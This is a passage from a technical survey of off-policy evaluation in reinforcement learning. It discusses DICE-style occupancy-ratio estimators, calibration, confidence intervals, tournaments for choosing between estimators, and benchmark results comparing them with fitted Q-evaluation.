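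In practice, each round also trains a classifier to identify which part of the updated weight the log supports. A cap limits very large ratios. The classifier class must be able to approximate the correct decision for every candidate ratio, so this step again requires a condition similar to completeness. The inequalities hold for the exact stopped value, but an estimate from a finite log can still exceed the true value.

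Van der Laan and Kallus tested the method in simulations where the log covered 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of contexts, with the gap either at the start or at a state the policy revisits. They ran 30 repetitions for each combination with 2,000 and with 10,000 samples. Whenever coverage was incomplete, coverage-stopped FORE had the smallest ratio error in all 240 runs at each sample size. With 10,000 samples, the median errors were:

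| Method | Ratio error | Value error |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage-stopped FORE | 0.032 | 0.0067 |
| Ordinary FORE, ratios capped at 20 afterwards | 0.626 | 0.124 |
| Ordinary FORE | 1.154 | 0.315 |

These errors are distances from the stopped ratio and the stopped value, which the other two methods do not try to estimate, so the large gap is unsurprising. The results under complete coverage are more informative, because stopping raised the ratio error only slightly there, from 0.050 to 0.054.

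### Repairing a fitted ratio

A fitted ratio may correctly show which pairs the target policy favours and still have the wrong scale. Van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use FORE to correct ratios from any estimator. They call a ratio calibrated if the result of one adjoint Bellman update, averaged over all pairs with the same fitted ratio, equals that ratio. The true ratio is calibrated because the update leaves it unchanged at every pair, but some wrong ratios are calibrated too.

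Isotonic Bellman calibration runs FORE with a very small class, the nondecreasing functions of the original fitted ratio, so it can stretch, shrink or merge the fitted values but never reverse their order. Suppose an estimator gives ratios of 1.1, 0.5 and 1.6 for "go", "wait" and "stay", which are wrong but in the right order. The first update would give 1.75, 0 and 1.5, putting "go" above "stay". The method therefore pools those two pairs and gives both a ratio of 1.67, which is their combined weight of 1 divided by their combined data share of 0.6. The next round gives the true ratios of 1.25, 0 and 2.5.

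If the original estimator had put "go" above "stay", the method would have returned 1.67, 0 and 1.67. These ratios are perfectly calibrated, but they give an estimated value of 0.33 instead of 0.5. Calibration can therefore use only the information in the original ordering. The theory bounds the average error in the ratio by the sum of the calibration error and the error of the best possible transformation, divided by 1 − γ. Only the calibration error is sure to shrink with more data, at a rate of about N^(−1/3), where N is the number of transitions or the number of starting states, whichever is smaller.

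The main experiment used D4RL, a public collection of logs from simulated robots. It covered twelve pairs of a log and a matching target policy, with 10,000 or 50,000 transitions, γ = 0.99 and ten replications. A second experiment used a continuing version of Cartpole with four behaviour policies, 50,000 transitions, γ = 0.995 and ten replications. With four estimators, this made 960 and 160 comparisons. Hyperparameters stayed fixed across tasks, so nobody tuned the methods against the true values. The table shows the mean absolute error in the value before and after calibration:

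| Estimator | D4RL | Cartpole |
|---|---|---|
| FORE with neural networks | 0.465 → 1.03 | 0.123 → 0.133 |
| DualDICE | 1.90 → 0.495 | 0.212 → 0.124 |
| MWL | 0.685 → 0.579 | 0.183 → 0.127 |
| NeuralDICE | 8.91 → 0.741 | 0.186 → 0.057 |

NeuralDICE here has the settings of BestDICE.

Calibration reduced the mean error across all estimators from 2.99 to 0.71 on D4RL and from 0.176 to 0.110 on Cartpole. Nearly three quarters of the D4RL improvement comes from one pair, the expert log for HalfCheetah, where the error fell from 20.1 to 0.18. Without that pair, the mean still falls from about 1.43 to 0.76. Calibration helped on eleven of the twelve D4RL pairs.

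Part of the gain may come from taking a median rather than from calibration. The calibrated estimate uses the median of ten models trained on different parts of the log, while the uncalibrated one comes from a single model. A median suppresses occasional extreme ratios even without calibration, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

Calibration also raised the mean error by 17% where help was most needed, when the effective sample size was below a tenth of the D4RL log. At larger effective sample sizes, it cut the mean error by 75% to 81%. FORE's value estimates became less accurate even though its calibration error on D4RL fell from 63.9 to 0.24. Before calibration, FORE had the largest calibration error of the four estimators on D4RL but the smallest value error, so a low calibration error is a poor sign of an accurate value estimate.

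Uncalibrated FORE was more accurate than the other uncalibrated methods in both experiments. These results are better evidence for FORE than the Gaussian test, because the true ratio was not supplied as a feature. However, FORE trained for up to 9,000 steps with batches of 8,192 transitions, while DualDICE and NeuralDICE trained for 5,000 steps with batches of 256. The comparison therefore does not show how much of FORE's advantage comes from removing the critic.

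### Successor-representation DICE

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Marginalized Importance Sampling* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2021) removes the critic by first learning the target policy's future visits. Its method, SR-DICE, starts from the same objective as DualDICE's derivation: half the average of x² over the data, minus the average of x over d^π. The second average is the target policy's value when x is treated as the reward. Computing this value from scratch for every candidate x would be slow, so SR-DICE learns in advance how the value depends on the reward.

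It does this with successor features, the expected discounted sum of a feature vector φ along the target policy's path:

ψ(s, a) = E[φ(s₀, a₀) + γφ(s₁, a₁) + …], starting from (s, a).

If x is a weighted sum of the features, x = wᵀφ, the objective becomes

½ · E[(wᵀφ(s, a))²] − (1 − γ) · wᵀE[ψ(s₀, a₀)],

which is convex in w. In the three-pair example, with one feature per pair, the policy makes one discounted visit to "go", none to "wait" and 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 to "stay". Multiplying by 1 − γ = 0.5 and dividing by the data shares gives the ratios 1.25, 0 and 2.5.

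SR-DICE does not need the behaviour policy. It assumes that the features can represent the ratio and that the learned ψ is accurate. A neural network learns ψ by temporal differences, the same kind of regression as in FQE, so it can diverge for the same reason. SR-DICE therefore avoids training two networks against each other but risks divergence, for which deep reinforcement learning has well-tested practical remedies, such as target networks.

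Fujimoto and colleagues proved that SR-DICE gives exactly the same value estimate as using the successor representation directly. Computing the ratio therefore doesn't improve the value estimate, though the ratio has other uses, such as weighting FQE.

The SR-DICE experiments used simulated robots and Atari games, which are much larger problems than those in the early DICE papers. Earlier ratio methods did worse than temporal-difference methods on every task, and their Atari estimates were unstable, with errors that often reached many orders of magnitude. SR-DICE also beat the earlier ratio methods, and its value estimates matched those of the direct successor method, as the theorem predicts. These results support the idea that training against a critic caused much of the earlier methods' error, but they give no reason to prefer ratios to value functions.

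### Q-MMR

Li and Jiang (2026), in *Q-MMR*, drop the requirement that the weights be occupancy ratios. Their method applies to problems with a fixed number of steps H and gives every logged state-action pair its own weight. All weights start at 1. At step h, the method chooses new weights so that, for every function f in a class,

(1/n) · Σ w_h · f(s_h, a_h) ≈ (1/n) · Σ w_(h−1) · f(s_h, π),

where the sums run over the n trajectories and f(s, π) averages f over the target policy's actions in s. The estimate of the return is the weighted sum of rewards, divided by n.

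Q-MMR does not fully avoid min-max optimization, because the class of functions f acts as a critic. It solves a separate min-max problem at each step. With linear features, the problem reduces to least squares and the final estimate equals that of linear FQE.

The only assumption about function classes is that this one contains Q^π. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the total return is then at most the sum of the mismatches left at each step, plus

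V_max · √(2 · log(2(H + 1)/δ)/n) · Σ ‖w_h‖, with the sum over steps 0 to H,

where ‖w_h‖ is the root-mean-square weight at step h and V_max is the largest possible return. The evaluator can compute this bound from the log, and the size of the function class does not appear in it. The proof replaces each reward with the difference between Q^π at the current pair and at the next state. When the weights match, these differences cancel from one step to the next, leaving only the target policy's return and random noise.

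This does not contradict the lower bounds for realisable Q-functions, because the weights can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Even moderate weights can give a loose bound. For example, the bound is about 5.6 for a return between 0 and 10, given ten steps, rewards between 0 and 1, 10,000 trajectories, δ = 0.05, perfect matching and a root-mean-square weight of 1.5 after the start.

Q-MMR does not use the behaviour policy's action probabilities, but its guarantee requires independent, complete trajectories. The weights at each step must not depend on what happened later, which can fail if the logging policies adapted to earlier trajectories. Unordered transitions do not meet the guarantee's requirements either, so the method covers only part of the behaviour-agnostic setting. Li and Jiang support it with theory and report no experiments.

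## How can one tell how wrong an estimate is?

A DICE estimator returns a single number, with no indication of how far it is from ρ(π). The estimate can be wrong because the log is finite, the function classes may not contain the true ratio or Q-function, and training may stop short of the saddle point. An evaluator who can't run the target policy therefore needs a range that is likely to contain the true value, and a way to choose between estimators or settings that give different answers.

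### CoinDICE

*CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) constructs confidence intervals in the behaviour-agnostic setting. If one collected many logs in the same way and computed a 95% confidence interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

The method starts from the linear program over occupancies, which has one flow constraint for every state-action pair. CoinDICE replaces these with one constraint for each of a chosen set of features φ(s, a):

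E[(1 − γ)φ(s₀, a₀) + ζ(s, a) · (γφ(s′, a′) − φ(s, a))] = 0.

The program then maximises E[ζ(s, a) · r] over all ζ ≥ 0 that satisfy these constraints. Fewer constraints can only raise this maximum. If some weighted sum of the features is constant, the increase is at most twice the largest error of the best linear approximation to Q^π. In the three-pair example, a constant feature on its own requires only that ζ average one. The program can then put all the weight on (B, stay) and return 1 instead of 0.5. Adding Q^π as a second feature brings the answer back to 0.5.

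Generalised empirical likelihood then accounts for the log's finite size. An ordinary average gives each of the n samples a weight of 1/n. CoinDICE also considers other sets of weights w whose f-divergence from equal weights is at most ξ/n. Each set represents a slightly different log and gives its own solution to the program. The confidence interval runs from the smallest of these solutions to the largest.

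For a plain average of many numbers, this procedure with the χ² divergence and ξ = 3.84 gives the textbook 95% interval, which is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The bootstrap has a similar logic, but it refits the estimator on many random resamples of the log, and each refit needs a separate optimisation. CoinDICE needs only two optimisations, one for each end of the interval.

Both ends are saddle-point problems. Let Q be a weighted sum of the features, and let

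ℓ = (1 − γ)Q(s₀, a₀) + ζ(s, a) · (r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

be one sample's contribution to the Lagrangian. The bounds are then

lower = min over Q, max over ζ ≥ 0, min over w of Σ wᵢℓᵢ,
upper = max over ζ ≥ 0, min over Q, max over w of Σ wᵢℓᵢ.

The innermost problem has an explicit solution. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the weights are proportional to exp(−ℓ/λ) for the lower bound and exp(ℓ/λ) for the upper bound, where λ is set so that the weights stay within the allowed divergence. The algorithm alternates between taking gradient steps on Q and ζ and updating the weights, but it updates the weights less often because each weight update requires a pass through the whole log.

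In the three-pair example, the standard error for 1,000 transitions with noisy rewards was about 0.02, so a typical 95% interval extends about 0.04 on either side of the estimate.

### What CoinDICE guarantees

As n grows, the probability that the interval contains ρ(π) approaches the probability that a χ² variable with one degree of freedom is at most ξ, which is 95% when ξ = 3.84. Earlier results for problems with many constraints would give many degrees of freedom and therefore a wider interval. With ten degrees of freedom, for example, ξ would have to be 18.3 to reach 95%, and the interval would be more than twice as wide.

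The theorem assumes independent transitions, a bounded ratio that belongs to its function class, a unique solution, and features that can represent Q^π. It describes the limit of an infinitely long log. For finite logs, Dai and colleagues proved that the interval, widened by κ at each end, contains the true value with probability at least

1 − 12 · exp(c₁ + 2(d_ζ + d_Q − 1) · log n − ξ/18).

Here d_ζ and d_Q are the VC dimensions of the two function classes, a measure of their flexibility, and c₁ depends on the classes but not on n. The main part of κ is 11Mξ/(6n), where M bounds the size of ℓ.

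This guarantee is too loose to use in most cases. With n = 10,000, both dimensions equal to 10 and c₁ left out, 95% confidence requires a ξ of about 6,400. κ is then about 1.2M, which is larger than the range of possible values. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is conservative and use the asymptotic version in their experiments.

### How often the intervals contained the true value

Each experiment drew 200 logs, computed an interval from each and counted how many intervals contained the true value. With 200 trials, a measured coverage rate near 95% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The comparison intervals came from importance-sampling estimates for individual trajectories, combined using Student's t-test, the bootstrap or a Bernstein inequality.

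In a problem with a single decision between two options, the target policy chose the better option with probability 0.95 and the behaviour policy with probability 0.55. CoinDICE's intervals were especially narrow, and their coverage was close to the intended level. Coverage was also close for the t-test and the bootstrap, but they did worse with little data.

CoinDICE's advantage was larger on Taxi and on FrozenLake, a grid world with very random movement. Both tasks used γ = 0.99. Noise lowered the FrozenLake behaviour policy's value to 0.24, compared with 0.74 for the optimal policy. On both tasks, CoinDICE's intervals were narrower than its rivals' and had more accurate coverage.

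The Reacher experiment used neural networks and 25 trajectories of 100 steps. Dai and colleagues compared the intervals with the median estimate of a large ensemble of networks trained on logged data, rather than with the target policy's true value, so the comparison leaves out any error that all the networks share. Coverage still fell short of the intended level, though it was better than with importance-sampling methods. Dai and colleagues suspect that training had not found the exact saddle point.

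### The minimax value interval

*Minimax Value Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization* (Jiang and Huang, 2020) addresses the error that arises when the function classes don't contain the true functions, which CoinDICE assumes is absent. Its interval relies on the double robustness of the Lagrangian L(ζ, Q), which equals ρ(π) if either ζ or Q is correct.

Suppose that the class for Q contains Q^π. For any fixed ζ, the true value must then lie between the smallest and largest values of L over that class. The evaluator can search for the ζ that gives the lowest upper bound and the one that gives the highest lower bound:

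U = min over ζ, max over Q of L(ζ, Q), and V = max over ζ, min over Q of L(ζ, Q).

If the class for ζ contains ζ* instead, the same argument works with the roles exchanged. For convex classes it produces the same two numbers, but now U is the lower bound and V the upper one. The evaluator therefore computes both and takes the smaller as the lower bound. The interval is valid if either class contains its true function. Its length measures how badly the other class is misspecified, and is zero if both classes contain their true functions.

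In the three-pair example, let the class for Q contain cQ^π for every c from 0 to 2, and let the only candidate ratio be 1 at every pair. L then ranges from 0.32 to 0.68, which includes the true value of 0.5. If the candidate is instead halfway between 1 and ζ*, L ranges from 0.41 to 0.59.

If neither class is right, the interval can be narrow and wrong. For example, when the only candidate ratio is 1 everywhere and the candidate value functions are Q^π multiplied by factors from 0 to 0.5, the interval runs from 0.32 to 0.41 and misses the true value. Jiang and Huang warn that the assumption about the classes can't be verified, and they leave open whether any interval could be valid without it.

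The interval can also reflect poor coverage. Without coverage there is no true ratio, so the interval must rely on the class for Q. For the log without (B, stay), suppose Q can take any value between 0 and 2 and the class for ζ is broad. The interval then runs from 0 to 0.5, the full range of values consistent with that log.

On Cartpole with neural networks, the two bounds swapped order as the network for Q grew, as the theory predicts. The interval was much shorter than one derived from MQL's error guarantee, but it often missed the true value when the log was small because the derivation ignores sampling error. With bootstrapping, the interval contained the true value in every trial and was only moderately longer, though no proof supports this remedy.

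The two methods therefore cover different errors:

| Source of error | CoinDICE | Minimax value interval |
|---|---|---|
| Finite log | covered, for long logs | left out unless bootstrapped |
| Function classes that miss the truth | left out | covered if one of the two classes is right |
| Training that stops short of the solution | left out | left out |
| Relevant information missing from the state | left out | left out |

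### Why the training loss cannot choose between estimates

In ordinary prediction, a developer can try many settings and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out data. This doesn't work with the saddle-point loss, because training adjusts ν to lower the loss and ζ to raise it. A low value may mean that ν is good or that ζ is bad.

DualDICE's loss can be misleading, as the three-pair example shows. At the correct solution, the loss is −0.9375 and the estimated value is 0.5. If ζ is zero everywhere and ν is half of ν*, the loss is also −0.9375, but the estimated value is 0. If ζ is zero everywhere and ν equals ν*, the loss is even lower, at −1.875.

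Training a new critic on held-out data to score each candidate would help, but the scores would depend on the critic's function class and on how well it trained. For Q-functions, squaring the residual from one logged next state requires no critic, but it brings back the double-sampling bias, so a wrong candidate can score better than a correct one.

Hyperparameters can change the estimate without any warning. DualDICE's best learning rate, for example, differed about thirtyfold between Cartpole and Reacher. With only logged data, two settings may both train smoothly and give ratios that average one, but produce different estimates of the policy's value. In *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem because practitioners use off-policy evaluation to tune learning algorithms, but the evaluation methods have their own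 hyperparameters.

### Tournaments between Q-functions

Liu and colleagues propose LSTD-Tournament, which chooses from a list of fitted Q-functions by using the candidates as one another's critics. The score of candidate Qᵢ is

max over k of |E[Q_k(s, a) · (Qᵢ(s, a) − r − γQᵢ(s′, a′))]|,

and the lowest score wins. Apart from sampling noise, Q^π scores zero because its residual averages to zero at every pair. In the three-pair example, suppose the only other candidate is 2 everywhere, which would give a value of 1. Its score is 1.36, so the method rejects it.

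The method scores any two candidates by using both functions as features and checking which one satisfies the LSTDQ equations. If one of them is Q^π, halving the error in the value takes about four times as much data. BVFT, which groups state-action pairs by their predicted values, needs about sixteen times as much for the same improvement. The LSTDQ method's error bound becomes very loose when two candidates are nearly multiples of each other.

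Liu and colleagues also designed a test that controls the quality of the candidates. They created versions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with 15 strengths of gravity or 15 levels of noise. One version served as the real environment and produced a log of 3,200 transitions. Each version also supplied a candidate Q-function, computed by averaging 128 simulated runs from each point where the selector needed a value. The candidates therefore didn't depend on whether a training run succeeded.

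LSTD-Tournament was the most reliable selector. Other methods sometimes beat it but failed badly when the real environment changed. BVFT mostly made the same choices as squared residuals. Selectors with access to the simulators were generally less accurate, despite having more information. Choosing was hardest when the candidates differed moderately, since very similar candidates give similar values and very different ones are easy to tell apart. Most methods also became less accurate as the share of data from the target policy fell.

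van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, use the differences Qᵢ − Qⱼ as critics. The ideal critic for Qᵢ would be its own error, Qᵢ − Q^π, and a difference comes close to this when Qⱼ is nearly right. Their method, pairwise Bellman validation (PBV), subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the difference. This limits the influence of poor candidates when none is exactly right. Its guarantee needs a condition on the data that can fail when the log differs greatly from the target policy. A weighted version avoids the condition by multiplying each sample by an estimated occupancy ratio.

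The table shows the mean absolute error in the value with 3,200 validation transitions. The Hopper columns use the benchmark from Liu and colleagues and show errors in units of total return. DeepOPE is a collection of target policies for simulated robots, and errors on it are shown as fractions of the gap between the best and worst policies in each environment.

| Selector | Hopper | Hopper, poor coverage | DeepOPE |
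|---|---|---|---|
| PBV | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |
| Weighted PBV | 2.31 | 5.25 | 0.598 |
| LSTD-Tournament | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalised critics | 3.09 | 8.04 | 0.597 |
| Squared residuals | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |

The tournaments clearly beat squared residuals, but on DeepOPE their typical error was still more than half the gap between the best and worst policies. The contents of the log mattered more than the choice of selector. When about one trajectory in eleven came from the target policy, weighted PBV's error on DeepOPE's robots fell to about 0.09.

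### Can a tournament choose between ratios?

The selectors that Liu and colleagues propose work only with Q-functions and models of the environment, so they can't choose between the ratios that DualDICE produces with different settings. van der Laan and colleagues fill this gap with adjoint PBV. It compares two candidate ratios, ζₐ and ζ_b, through the critic h = log(ζₐ/ζ_b), and gives ζₐ the score

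|(1 − γ) · E[h(s₀, a₀)] + E[ζₐ(s, a) · (γh(s′, a′) − h(s, a))]| − ((1 − γ)/4) · E[(√ζₐ(s, a) − √ζ_b(s, a))²].

The method finds each candidate's largest score against any rival and picks the candidate whose largest score is lowest. It needs only averages over held-out transitions and starting states, so it doesn't require training a critic. The same paper also extends LSTD-Tournament to ratios.

The guarantee for adjoint PBV limits the selected ratio's error to a multiple of the best candidate's error plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n. The multiple is proportional to 1/(1 − γ). The theorem assumes that every candidate ratio is positive, which rules out the true ratio in the three-pair example.

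In one test on Hopper, the log combined the occupancies of three deterministic policies in equal parts. The true ratio was therefore a known constant wherever the logged action matched the target policy's, and zero elsewhere. For each of 18 cases, van der Laan and colleagues trained 56 versions each of FORE and DualDICE, varying the network size, learning rate and training length. The ratio error here is the root-mean-square difference between the square roots of the selected and true ratios.

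| Candidates | Ratio error, adjoint PBV | Ratio error, extended LSTD-Tournament | Value error, adjoint PBV | Value error, extended LSTD-Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORE | 0.561 | 0.607 | 0.313 | 0.359 |
| DualDICE | 0.516 | 0.548 | 0.267 | 0.278 |
| Both | 0.537 | 0.580 | 0.411 | 0.433 |

Adjoint PBV was more accurate in every comparison. However, choosing from all 112 candidates gave a larger value error than choosing from either family alone. A perfect selector would never do worse with more candidates, so both selectors must have ranked some candidates that gave poor estimates above better ones.

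Selecting more accurate ratios did not consistently improve the final value estimates. On the main Hopper benchmark, weighted PBV had an error of 2.31 with ratios selected by adjoint PBV and 1.90 with ratios selected by the extended LSTD-Tournament. On DeepOPE, the choice of selection method made almost no difference.

The weighted method also has settings to choose. Van der Laan and colleagues capped ratios at 50 and flattened the selected ratio by taking its fifth root. Without the flattening, value errors were on average about 50% higher across five groups of tests. With more validation data, a square root sometimes worked better. Users of the tournament therefore don't have to choose a critic, but they still have to make simpler choices that affect the answer.

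### Checks on a fitted ratio

Some checks require only the fitted ratio and held-out data. The most informative is balance, which tests the flow constraints in the same way as MWL's critics. The imbalance of a fitted ratio ζ on a test function h is

(1 − γ) · E[h(s₀, a₀)] + E[ζ(s, a) · (γh(s′, a′) − h(s, a))].

It is zero for the true ratio, and for h = Q^π it equals the error in the estimated value. The table compares the true ratio in the three-pair example with a ratio of 1 at every pair:

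| Check | True ratio | Ratio of 1 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Largest value | 2.5 | 1 |
| Effective sample size | 53% of the log | 100% of the log |
| Imbalance when h is 1 at (A, wait) and 0 elsewhere | 0 | −0.4 |
| Imbalance when h = Q^π | 0 | 0.18 |
| Estimated value | 0.5 | 0.32 |

The mean of the estimated ratio should be close to 1, because the balance condition requires this when h is constant. A mean far from 1 shows that the ratio is wrong, but a mean of 1 is only weak evidence that it is right, particularly if the method enforces that mean during training.

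The largest ratios show whether a few transitions dominate the estimate. The evaluator can inspect those transitions and cap their ratios to see how much the estimate changes. A large ratio may still be correct, for example when the target policy often visits a state-action pair that is rare in the log. Pairs missing from the log have no ratios to inspect.

**The effective sample size** measures how concentrated the weights are. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest discarding candidates whose effective sample size is below 1% or 5% of the log's size. In the Hopper ratio test, the 5% threshold removed 167 of 3,024 FORE ratios and 4 of 3,024 DualDICE ratios. This check catches unstable ratios but favours ratios that are too flat, and a ratio of 1 everywhere gets a perfect score.

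**Checking balance on held-out test functions** can reveal a flat ratio. Useful choices for h include the state variables, indicators for particular regions and actions, and fitted Q-functions. The data should also be held out, because training reduces the imbalance on the training data. The evaluator should compare each imbalance with its standard error, since some of the many tests will show large imbalances by chance.

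Checking balance can also reveal missing coverage. In the log without (B, stay), transitions from (A, go) still end in B. If h is 1 at (B, stay) and 0 elsewhere, the imbalance is 0.25 times the ratio at (A, go). Setting that ratio to zero is the only way to remove this imbalance, but doing so would create an imbalance of at least 0.5 at (A, go).

The result still depends on the choice of test functions. Functions of the state alone can miss a ratio that describes the wrong policy, and a fitted Q-function gives the exact value error only if it equals Q^π. For any fitted Q, the imbalance equals the difference between the Lagrangian and dual readouts without the normalisation term. A large difference therefore shows that the ratio is wrong, but the difference can also be small for a wrong ratio if the fitted Q doesn't reveal the error.

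## How do these estimators compare with the alternatives in tests?

The papers that introduced DICE methods compared them mainly with other ratio estimators and with importance sampling, mostly on small tasks. An evaluator can also use fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), a doubly robust estimator or a learned model of the environment. A learned model predicts the next state and reward. The evaluator runs the target policy in the model and averages the returns. FQE and learned models don't need behaviour probabilities either, so not knowing how the data was collected is not in itself a reason to choose a ratio estimator.

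### Thirty-three estimators in 2019

Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, ran 33 estimators on eight environments, ranging from small graphs with as few as two steps to Enduro, an Atari racing game with 1,000 steps. They varied the amount of data, the randomness of the environment and the gap between the behaviour and target policies. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds and measured the target policy's true value by running it 10,000 times.

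The study is now mainly of historical interest because it left testing DualDICE, which was new at the time, to future work. It did include DualDICE's closest relative, the state-ratio method of Liu and colleagues.

No estimator was consistently the best. The table lists the recommended estimators and the share of conditions in which each came within 10% of the best result. Q(λ) extends FQE to multi-step updates. MAGIC blends doubly robust estimates for the first part of a trajectory with a learned value function for the rest.

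| Estimator | Conditions that favour it | Near the top |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC with FQE | function class far from the truth | 30.0% |
| FQE | random environment, very different policies | 23.7% |
| State-ratio method | long horizon, similar policies, good kernel | 19.0% |
| MAGIC with Q(λ) | function class far from the truth, ample computing power | 17.3% |
| Q(λ) | moderately different policies, ample computing power | 15.0% |
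| Weighted per-decision importance sampling | short horizon, similar policies | 4.7% |

Even MAGIC with FQE missed the 10% mark in 70% of the conditions. Every method did worse over long horizons, especially those that rely on importance weights. Regression-based methods had an advantage in random environments. When the recorded state left out relevant information, the doubly robust methods and their variants did much better than regression alone.

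The state-ratio method was highly competitive on long-horizon problems with few enough states to list in a table, even when the two policies differed greatly. With image inputs, it could fall behind other methods because a good kernel for images is hard to choose. Its theoretical advantage over long horizons therefore did not guarantee good results when it had to generalise between states.

### The 2021 benchmark

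Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, moved the comparison to larger tasks. Their benchmark, DOPE, supplies logs without behaviour probabilities, between 10 and 96 target policies for each task, and the true value of each policy. It has two parts:

- **RL Unplugged** has nine tasks with simulated bodies, from a cart and pole with 5 state variables to a humanoid with 67. The logs contain 40,000 to 3 million transitions from agents at different stages of training. The target policies come from algorithms that learned from these same logs, so coverage should be good.
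- **D4RL** has ten groups of tasks, including running robots, mazes and a robot hand. Its logs come from experts, random policies, partly trained agents and people. The target policies learned separately, by interacting with the simulator, so they may do things that the log rarely contains.

Fu and colleagues used three metrics. Absolute error is the distance between a policy's estimated and true values. Rank correlation compares the order of the policies by estimated value with their order by true value, and runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Regret@k is the true value of the best policy minus the highest true value among the k policies with the highest estimates.

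An estimator can do well on one metric and badly on another. In the three-pair example, the true values are 0.3 for always waiting, 0.433 for choosing "go" half the time, and 0.5 for always choosing "go". An estimator that returns 0.6, 0.733 and 0.8 overestimates every value by 0.3 but ranks the policies perfectly. One that returns 0.42, 0.41 and 0.40 has an average error of 0.08 but ranks them in reverse. Choosing the policy with its highest estimate, always waiting, gives a regret of 0.2, the worst possible.

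The DICE entry was Yang and colleagues' implementation of BestDICE. The variational power method (VPM) also estimates the occupancy ratio without behaviour probabilities, using repeated updates. The tables show medians across tasks, with γ = 0.995. Errors are in units of total discounted return, and regret is a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies.

| RL Unplugged | Absolute error | Rank correlation | Regret@5 |
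|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | 9.7 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| FQE, distributional | 12.7 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Doubly robust | 24.6 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| FQE, squared loss | 27.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Feed-forward model | 30.1 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| BestDICE | 31.4 | −0.11 | 0.44 |
| Importance sampling | 44.3 | −0.17 | 0.54 |
| VPM | 46.2 | 0.01 | 0.41 |

| D4RL | Absolute error | Rank correlation | Regret@1 |
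|---|---|---|---|
| FQE, squared loss | 398 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Doubly robust | 412 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| BestDICE | 530 | −0.19 | 0.38 |
| VPM | 586 | −0.05 | 0.28 |
| Importance sampling | 604 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

BestDICE had a moderate error in both parts, but its rankings were typically no better than random. On D4RL, its median error was a third larger than FQE's, and it came last on the other two metrics. FQE also ranked policies poorly there.

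Results varied widely between tasks, which the medians don't show. BestDICE had the lowest error of the five methods on several D4RL logs, including the random log for Hopper (122, compared with 261 for FQE) and the smallest of the plain mazes (22, compared with 80). But on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal, BestDICE's error was between 15 and 20 on three of the six logs, while no other method's error exceeded 1.6 on any of the six. This resembles GenDICE's failure in the sepsis simulators, where training gave huge ratios to a few rewarded states.

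DOPE also contains the kind of mixed log that motivated behaviour-agnostic methods. Four D4RL logs for the robot hand combine human demonstrations with data from a policy that imitates them. BestDICE showed no visible advantage over FQE on these logs, with a lower error on one (using a hammer) and a higher error on the other three (opening a door, twirling a pen and moving a ball).

These scores show how the methods stood in early 2021, before FORE, successor-representation DICE and the recent tools for choosing between estimates.

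### Robot-arm tasks in 2026

More recently, Biswas and colleagues compared three DICE methods with their own estimator, Mixed-AC. Mixed-AC learns a value function from a blend of one-step and two-step Bellman residuals, using a critic built from predictions of future states. It needs consecutive transitions and estimated behaviour probabilities, so it does not fully fit the behaviour-agnostic setting.

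The study used two small simulated problems and four tasks from MetaWorld, a benchmark in which a robot arm manipulates objects. One of the simulated problems hides part of the state. The MetaWorld tasks have 39 state variables and four continuous actions, and each log contains 5,015 transitions. The behaviour policy mixed the target policy with much noisier exploration. The target policy's share was 20% on the door task and 40% on the others. With γ = 0.9 and 100 repetitions, the mean squared errors in the total discounted return were:

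| Task | Mixed-AC | DualDICE | GenDICE | BestDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, fully observed | 0.047 | 0.120 | 1.783 | 0.004 |
| Simulated, partly observed | 0.001 | 0.126 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| Open a door | 0.115 | 0.641 | 0.125 | 0.436 |
| Open a drawer | 0.077 | 0.165 | 0.081 | 0.110 |
| Press a button | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| Open a faucet | 0.159 | 0.826 | 0.324 | 0.693 |

Mixed-AC had the lowest error on five of the six tasks, although its lead over GenDICE on the door and drawer tasks could be due to chance. GenDICE beat BestDICE on five tasks, contrary to the recommendation from the 2020 ablations, but on the remaining task its error was about 450 times that of BestDICE.

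DualDICE returned negative ratios most often on the door task, even though every training run finished normally. These negative ratios are unlikely to explain most of its error there, because BestDICE cannot return negative ratios and still had two thirds as much error.

The comparison of DualDICE with GenDICE and BestDICE is not quite fair, because DualDICE trained for 10,000 steps on batches of 512 transitions, while the other two trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 2,048 and so processed 40 times as many samples. They also used deeper networks.

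Biswas and colleagues measured FQE's error differently, by averaging the squared error over individual starting states. This average can't be smaller than the squared error of the mean value over the same states. FQE scored 0.018 and 0.022 on the simulated problems and 0.089 on the drawer task, which implies that it estimated the policy's value more accurately than DualDICE on all three, even though it used only about half of each log. Its scores of 0.69 and 1.96 on the door and faucet tasks don't show which method was more accurate.

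DualDICE is still a common baseline for new methods. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, used it to represent the family in tests on three D4RL tasks. DualDICE was less accurate than FORE before calibration in van der Laan and Kallus's calibration experiments, which did not include FQE.

### Why the early results did not carry over

DualDICE's estimates were close to the true value in every control task in its original paper, but in later tests DICE methods did worse than FQE, learned models or newer ratio estimators. There are several possible explanations, some better supported than others.

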